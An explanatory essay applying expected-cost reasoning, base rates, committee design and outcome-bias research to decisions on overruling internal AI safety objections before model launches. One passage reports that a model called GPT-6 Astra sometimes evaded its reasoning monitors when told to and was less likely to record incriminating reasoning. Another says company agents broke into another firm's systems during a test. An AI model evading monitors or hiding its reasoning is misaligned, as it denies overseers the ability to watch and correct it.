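# When overruling an internal AI safety objection is the right call

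## Objections, overrides and the difference between a good decision and a good result

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before release, and the testers sometimes conclude that the release should not go ahead as planned, perhaps because the model gives real help with something dangerous or because a safeguard fails too often. Executives hear them out and sometimes launch anyway. The launch then looks reckless if harm follows, and the objectors look timid if it doesn't. But the result doesn't settle whether the executives decided well given what they knew, so we need separate terms for the quality of a decision and the quality of its result.

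An *objection* is a stated view, from staff or an internal review body, that a launch should not go ahead as planned because of safety concerns. A researcher's email asking for two more weeks of testing counts, as does a committee's formal finding that the safeguards are inadequate. Unvoiced concerns do not count, because nobody can overrule them. An *override* is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to proceed without satisfying an objection.

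An objection is a *false alarm* if the launch did not have the flaw the objector feared. A *miss* is a flawed launch that went ahead, either because nobody objected or because somebody overruled the person who did. A smoke detector has no equivalent of the second case, because it misses a fire only by staying silent.

Both terms depend on whether the flaw existed, not on whether it caused harm. A model can be released with exactly the weakness the objector described and do no damage because no attacker happened to look for it. That is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not, and the objector was still right. When executives accept an objection and cancel a launch, often nobody finds out whether the objection was a false alarm.

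### Launches that meet an objection part of the way

A developer facing a safety objection can launch as planned, not launch, delay, limit the launch to fewer users or features, or add safeguards. If a change resolves the whole objection, there is no override. If it resolves only part, the developer has overruled only the rest and needs to justify only that. For example, suppose a tester objects that a model helps people break into computers and that its filter fails in long conversations. If executives restrict access to the hacking features but don't fix the filter, they have overruled the tester only about the filter.

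In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also had reason for caution because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

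By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and had trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests (attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions), compared with 59% for its predecessor. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

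OpenAI released Astra two days later and openly described a weakness in it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model sometimes evaded the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to, and it was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. This is *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. OpenAI mentions no staff objection in any of these posts, so Astra is not an example of an override. If a staff member had objected to the weaker monitoring and OpenAI had launched without answering the objection, that would have been an override on one point in a launch that was cautious in most other ways.

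### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI has publicly set out who holds which powers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers models that could cause what the company calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It applies to three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the lower danger level, "High", must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model at the higher level, "Critical", must also have them during development.

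The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges this. Staff compile one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, with an estimate of the residual risk. The SAG can then recommend release if it finds the safeguards sufficient, recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release if it finds them insufficient, or ask for more testing. OpenAI says the SAG will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which slightly favours launching.

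OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, which the chief executive or a designee can reject. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the SAG can't block a decision by delaying it. The board of directors can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

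On paper that is a ladder with a check at the top. Some of the rungs are weaker than they look:

- Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms and leadership may reappoint them, so the people whose job is to object hold their seats at the pleasure of the people they would be objecting to.
- The chair makes any final decisions the SAG needs. A member who objects can therefore lose inside the committee, and the recommendation that reaches the chief executive may be to launch.
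- No step in the procedure sends a rejected recommendation to the board automatically. The board has to choose to look.
- Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and they can report a suspected breach of the policy. They cannot stop a launch.

Many possible objections never enter this procedure. If an employee thinks a chatbot will make some lonely users lonelier, the harm is real but far below the bar of thousands of deaths, so OpenAI handles it by other means.

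There is also some tension between the chief executive's power to reject the SAG's advice and OpenAI's commitment not to release a High or Critical model until its safeguards suffice. The most natural way to reconcile them is to assume that, in an override within the policy, the chief executive disagrees with the SAG's finding that the safeguards do not sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a number, so an executive can believe in good faith that the safeguards are sufficient, and an outsider will have trouble showing otherwise.

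This structure was still the published one in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold for the harms it covers (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident) and adds a duty to write down why a risk is acceptable. However, it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on a release. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version was in preparation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on rules for documenting the safety of training runs in late September. No new version appeared in the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from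 7 October to 9 November.

### Four combinations of reasoning and result

Suppose the chief executive rejects the SAG's advice, launches, and a year passes without trouble. This does not show that the decision was good. As Helzner (2026) explains in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a paper on measuring the quality of decisions, the outcome of a choice usually depends on how some uncertainty resolves, which the decision maker cannot control.

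Helzner's alternative is to judge choices by a stated standard of reasoning, which in the paper is expected utility. A person assigns a probability to each thing that might happen and a value to each consequence, multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Helzner then asks how closely someone's choices follow that rule, whatever the results. This is most of what a judge of an override needs, but a person can follow the rule faithfully from foolish probabilities. An executive who puts the chance of harm at one in a million because the launch date is fixed has reasoned badly, even if the arithmetic is correct. Good reasoning therefore also requires a fair reading of the evidence that was available or that a reasonable effort would have found.

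Good reasoning can lead to a bad result, or the reverse. For example, a driver plans to cross a mountain pass in winter. A passenger objects that the road will be icy, and the driver goes anyway.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning | The driver reads the latest road report, finds the pass clear and gritted, fits winter tyres and sets off. The road is dry and everyone arrives. | The driver makes the same checks. A pipe has burst since the report came out, one bend has frozen over, and the car hits the barrier. |
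| Bad reasoning | The driver checks nothing, has worn summer tyres and wants to be home for dinner. The pass is icy, the car slides twice, and everyone arrives. | The same driver sets off on the same tyres. The car slides once and leaves the road. |

The passenger's objection was a false alarm only on the dry road. On the frozen bend, the passenger was right about the ice and the driver still decided well, so a correct objection doesn't necessarily make the override a mistake. For the driver with the worn tyres, ignoring the objection would still have been a bad decision even if the road had turned out to be dry and the objection a false alarm.

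The careless driver who gets home safely is the troublesome case, because that driver has had a near miss but will probably remember it as proof that the passenger worries too much.

### Two biases, and two positions to test

Knowing how a decision turned out invites two errors, both of which psychologists have produced in experiments. *Outcome bias* is rating the same decision as better or worse because of its result. *Hindsight bias* is an error about probability, in which people who know the result believe it was more predictable than it was. The two often occur together, and people confuse them.

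Fixing the probability separates hindsight bias from outcome bias. Suppose a reviewer accepts that the best estimate before a launch was a 5% chance of harm, and the harm then occurs. If the reviewer later insists that anyone could have seen it coming, that is hindsight bias. If the reviewer still agrees that the figure was 5% but marks the executives down because the harm occurred, that is outcome bias. Both biases can favor executives as easily as they count against them. After a launch that causes no harm, the risk seems always to have been small and the decision to take it seems shrewd.

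All of this bears on two claims that people make about overrides, and neither is silly.

The case for letting executives overrule objections is that some objections are overcautious and delay does harm. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. It also warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems. Each week of delay harms someone waiting for a tool that would have found a hole in a hospital's network. These are the company's own accounts, but it would be surprising if caution had no drawbacks. The size of those drawbacks helps determine the *decision threshold*, the probability of harm above which delay is better than launch. The *base rate*,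 the share of all launches that have the serious flaw in question, also matters, because when the flaw is rare even careful reviewers will raise many false alarms.

In objectors' defense, a successful launch does not show that the objection was wrong. Helzner accepts that outcomes can be a proxy for the quality of decisions under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. AI launches fit these assumptions poorly because the company earns the revenue while other people bear much of the harm, and nobody has a long run of similar models from which to learn the odds.

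Suppose the objectors to a launch put the chance of serious harm at 10%, the executives put it at 1%, and an outsider thinks each figure equally likely to be right. If the launch goes well, the outsider's confidence in the objectors' figure should fall only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%, because a good result was likely on either figure. If serious harm follows, it should rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Learning from a result is therefore not always a bias, and a bad result can be much stronger evidence than a good one. Twenty harmless launches in a row would lower the outsider's confidence in the objectors' figure from 50% to about 13% if the launches were comparable, but launches of successively more capable AI models mostly are not.

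## When the expected costs favour launching over an objection

Overruling a safety objection means risking the harm the objector fears to avoid the losses from delay. Those losses are certain, and delay seldom removes the whole risk. If both sides agreed on the possible losses and their probabilities, they could decide whether to launch by comparing the expected costs of launching and waiting. They usually can't agree, but by making the comparison they can still see which disagreements could change the decision.

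### The probability at which delay starts to pay

Call the probability that launching now leads to a serious loss *p*, and the size of that loss *L*. Delay costs *D*. It also leaves some probability, *r*, that the same loss happens anyway, perhaps because the repair doesn't work or because a competitor releases a model with the same weakness. The expected cost of launching is *pL* and the expected cost of waiting is *D* + *rL*, so launching is cheaper when

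*p* < *r* + *D*/*L*

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Suppose a delay costs $20 million, the loss would be $500 million, and a 1% risk remains after the delay. The threshold is then 0.01 + 20/500, or 5%. If an executive puts *p* at 3%, the expected cost is $15 million for launching and $25 million for delaying, so the executive should launch. At 10%, the expected cost of launching rises to $50 million while that of delaying stays at $25 million, so the executive should delay. These figures are invented, and everything below reuses them so that the effect of each change is easy to see. *L* should include injuries to people outside the company, and *D* should include whatever users go without while they wait.

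The size of the risk matters less than how much of it a delay would remove. An objector may be right that a launch carries a 10% risk, but if waiting would only reduce it to 8%, the company would pay $20 million to avoid $10 million of expected loss. An objection is therefore stronger when it comes with a workable fix.

Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, in which a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. That point depends on how much treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy. If it helps the sick nineteen times as much as it harms the healthy, treatment makes sense from odds of 1 to 19, a 5% chance of disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria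 even when they think it not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung. Similarly, a safety objection that is not very likely to be right may justify delaying a launch by two weeks, but cancelling a product calls for much more certainty.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a rule for AI releases. A developer should deploy when the odds that the model is unsafe are no greater than the loss from an unnecessary delay divided by the loss from an unsafe launch. A regulator who thinks an unsafe launch is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay should require those odds to be no higher than 1 to 100.

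The best delay may also be shorter than the one the objector wants. Suppose *p* is 8%, each week of waiting costs $5 million, and every two weeks of work halves the remaining risk. Launching at once has an expected cost of $40 million. Waiting two or four weeks lowers the total to $30 million, but waiting eight weeks raises it to $42.5 million, more than launching at once. An executive could therefore be right to refuse an eight-week delay but wrong to refuse a three-week delay for the same flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, the best pre-release window similarly shrinks in steps as delay becomes more expensive, and widens when the new model is a bigger jump in capability.

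### Why most objections can be false alarms and still deserve a delay

To estimate *p* from an objection, an executive needs to know how common the flaw is and how often this reviewer raises false alarms.

Suppose 2% of launches have a serious flaw, and a reviewer objects to 80% of the flawed launches and 10% of the sound ones. Over 1,000 launches, the reviewer would raise 16 correct objections and 98 false alarms. When this reviewer objects, the chance of a serious flaw is therefore 16 out of 114, or 14%.

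So heeding the objections is still right, even though 86% of them are false alarms. If a flaw always leads to the loss, the 14% chance that an objection is right is nearly three times the threshold, and launching over it has an expected cost of $70 million, against $25 million for waiting. An executive who has seen six out of seven objections come to nothing may lose patience with the reviewer, but that record doesn't justify ignoring the next objection.

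A reviewer who flags half of all sound launches produces the same 16 correct flags but 490 false alarms, so a launch that draws an objection has about a 3% chance of being flawed. Waiting still costs $25 million, while launching now has an expected cost of $16 million, so overriding the objection is right. The two costs are equal when the reviewer flags about 31% of sound launches.

The totals in the table show how much this matters over many launches, assuming, as before, that every delay costs $20 million and leaves a 1% risk.

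| What the developer does | Launches delayed, per 1,000 | Flawed launches released at once | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delays | 0 | 20 | $10.0 billion |
| Always heeds the reviewer who flags 10% of sound launches | 114 | 4 | $4.9 billion |
| Always heeds the reviewer who flags 50% of sound launches | 506 | 4 | $14.7 billion |
| Always delays | 1,000 | 0 | $25.0 billion |

A developer that always obeyed the jumpy reviewer would do worse than one with no reviewer, even though the jumpy reviewer catches as many flaws as the careful one.

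A lower base rate can also reverse the decision. If only one launch in 200 had the flaw, the chance of it after an objection from the careful reviewer would be less than 4%, and launching would be the better choice. Arguments about overrides often go unresolved because a developer that has released a dozen major models can't know whether the base rate is 2% or 0.5%. Objectors tend to assume the higher figure and executives the lower, and either may be sincere.

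A flaw also doesn't always cause a loss. If only one flawed launch in three caused the $500 million loss, a 14% chance of a flaw would mean a 4.7% chance of the loss, and launching would have the slightly lower expected cost. An executive can therefore accept everything the objector says about the flaw and still be right to launch, even if the flaw turns out to be real.

The analysis so far treats an objection as a yes or no, but real objections usually come with reasons. A tester who can reproduce a harmful output has much stronger evidence than one who says the model feels unsafe. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure wrongly reports such an output one time in 100, a reproduced finding favours the view that the model can produce it by 100 to 1. Starting from a 2% base rate, that raises the probability to 67%. An executive who dismisses the finding because the same tester has raised false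 alarms before is relying on the tester's record when the relevant figure is the procedure's error rate.

### What a clean test is worth against an objection

An executive who doubts an objection can order another test instead of simply overruling it. Passing the test brings the chance of a flaw from 14% to below 5% only if flawed models pass less than about a third as often as sound ones. If the test catches 70% of flawed models and never fails a sound one, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw to 4.7%, which justifies the override. If it catches only half, the chance is still 7.5%. The test also has to be able to fail for reasons the reviewer might have missed, so rerunning the reviewer's own method adds little.

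The rarer the failure, the more prompts the test needs. Suppose a sound model never gives the harmful answer. If a flawed one gives it once in 100 prompts, 113 clean prompts are enough to get below 5%. If it gives it once in 1,000, the test needs about 1,130 prompts, and at once in 10,000 it needs about 11,300. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

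Benchmark prompts are rarely as independent as this arithmetic assumes. Test writers often produce them in families from one template, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse the others in its family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation within each, Kaur estimates that a test's effective size is only about 29% of its apparent size, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones. Test prompts also differ from what people type. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers send.

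A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Developers can partly address this by running the same test on a model known to have the flaw and measuring how often the test catches it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the detection rate. An executive who overrules an objection because "the tests were clean" should know that rate, since without it nobody can tell whether the tests would have found the problem.

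Clean tests can still be very strong evidence about common failures. Kaur shows that when the worry is a harm that appears in one answer in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence of safety than a single harmful answer is of danger. For harms rarer than roughly one in 750, the single harmful answer is the stronger evidence. If the model has one of two possible harm rates, one twice the other, and the higher is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 independent clean prompts would not halve the odds that it has the higher rate. An executive can reasonably rely on tests when the objection is about rude answers, but the case for launching needs some other kind of evidence when the objection is about a rare and catastrophic misuse.

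### What happens when every reviewer has a veto

A large developer may send a launch past separate reviewers for cybersecurity, biology, child safety, privacy and law. If any of them can stop it, their mistakes accumulate. If five independent reviewers each wrongly block 10% of sound launches, the chance that all five approve a sound launch is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so together they block 41%. Ten such reviewers would block 65%.

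*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how the arrangement of an organisation's decision makers affects the errors it makes. It compares a hierarchy, in which a project must win approval at each level, with a polyarchy, in which any one approval is enough. If both have the same two reviewers, each as skilled as the careful one above, the hierarchy blocks 19% of sound launches and lets through 4% of flawed ones, while the polyarchy blocks only 1% of sound launches but lets through 36% of flawed ones.

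Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to committees by working out how many approvals they should require. Raising the requirement stops more bad projects but also more good ones. The best requirement is the smallest number of approvals at which launching has the lower expected cost, given the other reviewers' objections. Each approval from a careful reviewer multiplies the odds that the launch is sound by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each objection divides them by 8. With the figures from the running example, the best rule for five reviewers is to launch if at least three approve.

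| Objections needed to stop a launch, out of five | Sound launches blocked | Flawed launches released | Expected cost per 1,000 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone has a veto) | 41% | 0.03% | $10.5 billion |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% | $2.6 billion |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 6% | $1.3 billion |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% | $3.0 billion |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% | $6.9 billion |

Giving all five reviewers a veto costs more than the $10.0 billion cost of having no reviewers. A majority vote costs about an eighth as much. Sah and Stiglitz also prove that as a committee grows, the best number of approvals to require grows more slowly than the committee. A developer that adds a review team after every scare and still requires everyone's consent will become steadily more overcautious, however good each team is.

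On these figures, if only one of five reviewers objects, there is only a 0.04% chance that the flaw exists. But that assumes the other four looked for the same flaw. If only one tester tried the model in very long conversations, the other approvals are no evidence about long conversations, and the chance of a flaw goes back up to 14%. An executive therefore has to find out who examined what before counting approvals. The five reviewers in the example at the start of this discussion each have a different speciality, so they are much closer to five separate experts than to a committee checking for the same flaws.

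Specialists raise separate false alarms, so a rule that any objection stops a launch can still produce too many vetoes. The sensible response is to drop that rule and judge each objection against the threshold for its own kind of harm.

Requiring unanimity makes sense when the possible loss is enormous. If delay removed the risk entirely, a lone objection out of five would justify waiting once the loss reached about 2,500 times the cost of the delay. For a $20 million delay, that is $50 billion, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions. But this still assumes that 2% of launches have such a flaw. If only one in 1,000 did, the loss would have to reach about $1 trillion. Whether a single biosecurity reviewer should have a veto therefore depends on how common such flaws are, which nobody has measured.

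*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can take some action for the common good. If the action is harmful, and each of the *N* members has an independent probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, a larger group is more likely to include someone who greatly overestimates the action's value, and that person can take it alone. The paper notes that the reverse problem arises when any one member can *stop* something good, and gives the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

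"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that each person ask what would be true if their own vote decided the matter. A reviewer with a veto should suppose that everyone else is willing to launch, and ask whether their own evidence still looks strong. The paper also suggests a majority vote. Its slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", suits overrides because it separates objecting from vetoing. The curse is a reason to be careful about who can block a launch, but it gives employees no reason to stay quiet, because writing down a concern adds information without stopping anything.

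The curse also applies to launches. If five companies could each release a model with the same dangerous ability, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release it. An executive could use this to argue for overriding an objection, because if a rival is going to release something equivalent, *r* is high and delay achieves little. The argument can be correct, but if every company makes it about the others, none of them will wait. An executive who relies on it should have evidence about a specific rival's plans.

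*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) presents a theory of reliable organisations that counts both wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back, and uses it to study NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle. It is easy to design for one of these errors and forget the other. *Acceptable Risks* (Heimann, 1997), which compares NASA with the US drug regulator, describes agencies whose political superiors tell them both not to hold back important technology and not to allow any major accident. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) examines organisations that get trapped in "cycles of failure". These cycles probably arise partly because the two errors aren't equally visible. After an accident, everyone can see the ignored objection, so the organisation adds checks. After several quiet years, people notice the cost of those checks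 and start to remove them.

### Launches that can be undone, and launches that can't

The threshold is not the same for every launch, even when *p* is. Much depends on whether the developer can take the model back.

Suppose a company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. Its monitoring would notice the harm in four cases out of five, and withdrawal would then prevent nine-tenths of the loss. The expected loss from a flaw falls from $500 million to $140 million, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 15%. The careful reviewer's objection still means a 14% chance of a flaw, but that is now just below the threshold, so launching is slightly better than waiting.

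The ability to withdraw a model is of little use without monitoring that would detect a problem, because nobody would know to withdraw it. An executive who justifies an override by saying "we can always roll it back" is also claiming that the company would find out about a problem, and should be asked how quickly.

Some releases can't be undone. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy and keep it, so *L* stays at its full size. Delay keeps the choice open, because a company that waits can still launch next month. Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly thought that a few could do little harm. He might have been right on average about importing small animals, but this mistake was permanent, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

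The expected-cost formula also works poorly for permanent and very large losses. It treats a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. That is reasonable for someone who will make many similar bets and can absorb the bad ones, but not when a loss would end the company or kill people who never agreed to the bet, because later successes won't make up for it. One way to allow for this is to cap *p* for such harms, however expensive the delay is. A "sufficiently minimize" rule does something close to this, although a rule without a number leaves the executive to choose the cap.

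*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when to release AI weights. In it, a developer can use the waiting period to give the AI to selected defenders, such as people who protect computer networks. The longer the wait, the more likely they are to have it by general release. If such handovers finish at a steady rate of two a year, a three-month wait gives a 39% chance that they have it in time. The model also includes the harm that accumulates during the wait. Any delay therefore adds to *D*, but time spent preparing defenders, unlike time spent arguing about whether to launch, also lowers *r*.

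A limited release is often better than either a full launch or waiting. Suppose the careful reviewer has objected, and the company offers the model to one user in 50. The trial costs $5 million, any harm during it is a fiftieth of its full size, and it reveals four flaws in five. If it reveals one, the company delays the full launch to fix it. The expected cost of this plan is about $23 million, compared with $25 million for waiting and $70 million for launching. If the trial would reveal only half of flaws, the plan's expected cost rises to about $43 million, and waiting is much better. The plan and waiting have equal expected costs when the trial reveals about 77% of flaws.

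Trials of this sort are good at finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. A flaw that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would stay hidden through 10,000 independent conversations about 90% of the time. Selected users may also behave better than the public, which is a serious problem if the objection is about criminals. So restricting access, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber features, can reduce harm effectively while revealing little about whether the objector was right.

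### Who pays for the delay, and who pays for the harm

So far *D* and *L* have been totals for everyone. An executive is more likely to feel the company's share of each, and that can change the answer a great deal.

Suppose the developer bears $18 million of the $20 million delay, mostly in lost sales, but only $50 million of the $500 million loss. Strangers bear the rest. The threshold is then 0.01 + 18/50, or 37%, for the company, but 5% for society. If an objection implies a risk between 5% and 37%, the company would profit from overruling it, but everyone together would be better off if the company heeded it. The careful reviewer's 14% falls in that range. This can happen even when everyone is honest and careful and the executive's spreadsheet is accurate.

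The distortion comes from the difference between the two shares. If the developer bore 10% of both the delay and the loss, its threshold would be the correct 5%. A company can also be too cautious. If it withholds a useful medical tool, it may lose little revenue while patients lose a lot, and a lawsuit over one injury could cost it more than the injury itself. But for a commercial launch under competitive pressure, being too willing to launch seems much more common, because lost weeks of sales fall almost entirely on the company and the victims of misuse are mostly strangers. The release window in *The Oracle's Gambit* likewise maximises the laboratory's own payoff, so it shortens as the laboratory's costs of delay rise.

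Reviewers have skewed incentives too. If managers blame a reviewer for every miss but never for a needless delay, the reviewer's safest choice is to object to nearly everything. As the false-alarm rate rises towards the jumpy reviewer's 50%, executives become right to ignore the objections. They will then also ignore the rare objection that matters, because it looks like the others. Managers can avoid this by counting false alarms without punishing reviewers for them, and by asking for a probability and a reason with each objection.

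An outsider can check whether an override was self-serving by calculating the highest *p* at which launching was justified for the company, and the highest at which it was justified for everyone affected, taken together. If the executives' stated estimate falls below both, their incentives made no difference. If it falls between them, the company took a gamble that was justified for itself but not for the whole group, whatever happened next.

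### What one launch can prove, and what twenty can

In the earlier example, the objector put the chance of harm at 10% and the executive put it at 1%. In the table, a strength of 10 to 1 means that the record is ten times as probable under the favoured estimate as under the other.

| Record | Which estimate it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| One harmless launch | Executive's | 1.1 to 1 |
| Twenty harmless launches | Executive's | 6.7 to 1 |
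| One harmful launch | Objector's | 10 to 1 |
| One harmful launch among twenty | Objector's | 1.6 to 1 |

One disaster is about as much evidence as 24 quiet launches. But a disaster after a long quiet stretch is weak evidence that the objectors were right, because even the executive's figure allows for an occasional disaster. A critic who treats one failure in twenty launches as proof that the objectors were right overstates the case almost as badly as the executive who points to one success.

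Weak evidence can change a decision only if the decision was already close. If an outsider gives each side's estimate equal weight, the average risk is 5.5%, slightly over the 5% threshold, so waiting is better. After two harmless launches of comparable models, the average is still 5.1%. After three it is 4.9%, and the next launch should go ahead. For a launch whose threshold is 1%, the same three results would not change the decision.

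Without a rival estimate to compare it with, a clean record puts only a loose limit on the risk. After twenty harmless launches, the true rate of harm could still be about 14% at the 95% confidence level, because a 14% rate would produce twenty harmless launches in a row about 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of trials, a quick approximation that Kaur credits to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives 15%. Showing that the rate is below the 5% threshold takes 59 harmless launches in a row, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299, far more major launches than any AI developer has made.

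Successive launches by one company aren't independent either. They share safeguards, staff and habits, so a blind spot in one is probably present in the others, and attackers may not have tried to exploit any of them yet. Under the correction Kaur uses for families of test prompts, a correlation of 0.1 would make twenty launches equivalent to about seven independent ones, and would raise the upper limit from 14% to about 35%. Kaur treats this kind of substitution as a rough approximation, and the correlation here is a guess, but a positive correlation would clearly raise the limit.

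Testing for the flaw is often a better way to find out who was right than waiting for harm. Suppose the objector put the chance that a filter fails in long conversations at 80%, and the executive put it at 10%. After the launch, staff can test the filter in long conversations. If it fails, the result favours the objector by 8 to 1, even if no attacker ever noticed the flaw. If it holds, the result favours the executive by 4.5 to 1. Either result is stronger evidence than twenty weeks without an incident, and the test takes an afternoon.

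## Experiments on how knowing the result changes the verdict

Most people who judge an override after a launch know whether anything went wrong. Psychologists have measured how much that knowledge changes a verdict, usually by writing one account of a decision with two endings, one good and one bad, and asking people to rate the decision. If the account contains everything the decision maker knew, the ending shouldn't affect the rating, but it usually does.

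### A bypass operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical decisions to rate. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

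The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. On the scale's labels, that is a drop from roughly "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" to a tie between operating and not operating. Yet the odds favored operating. If the life expectancy of 70 is for patients who survive the operation, operating gives 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years of life, against 10 without it, even before counting the relief from pain.

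Students showed the bias in 44% of the matched pairs, rating the success higher than the failure. They rated the failure higher in 9% and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the gap. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result ought to count. Seven said it shouldn't, and those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the result, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

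The students may not have believed the story, because real doctors know things that a paragraph leaves out, and a death might suggest a mistake. Baron and Hershey therefore ran an experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the gambler has no hidden information. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people gave him 7.5 if he gambled and won, and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. The gap between wins and losses averaged 9.9 points over all the gambles, compared with 3.5 to 5.0 points for medical decisions on the same scale in another experiment.

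People also rated the man for turning down a gamble. He scored 15.1 if he took the $200 and then learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have paid $300. Similarly, if a developer heeds an objection and a rival then releases a comparable model without trouble, the delay will probably look more foolish than it was.

Baron and Hershey tested whether people would judge a decision by its result even when the worse reasoning led to the better result. They asked 111 members of a class on decision making to imagine another student drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck has 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knows the mix in the other. In one condition, the student draws from the unknown deck, puts the card back, and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is a mistake if the first card was red, because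 that suggests the unknown deck has more red cards, and sensible if it was black. So a student who loses both draws has reasoned better than one who wins both. Participants then said whether they would let this student choose for them again, and at what price. Of the 29 people who saw two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less willing. Of the 29 who saw two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing.

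### Larger samples

Twenty students is a tiny sample, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one version, so no one could copy an earlier answer. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and usually call 0.8 large. The *d* was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient.

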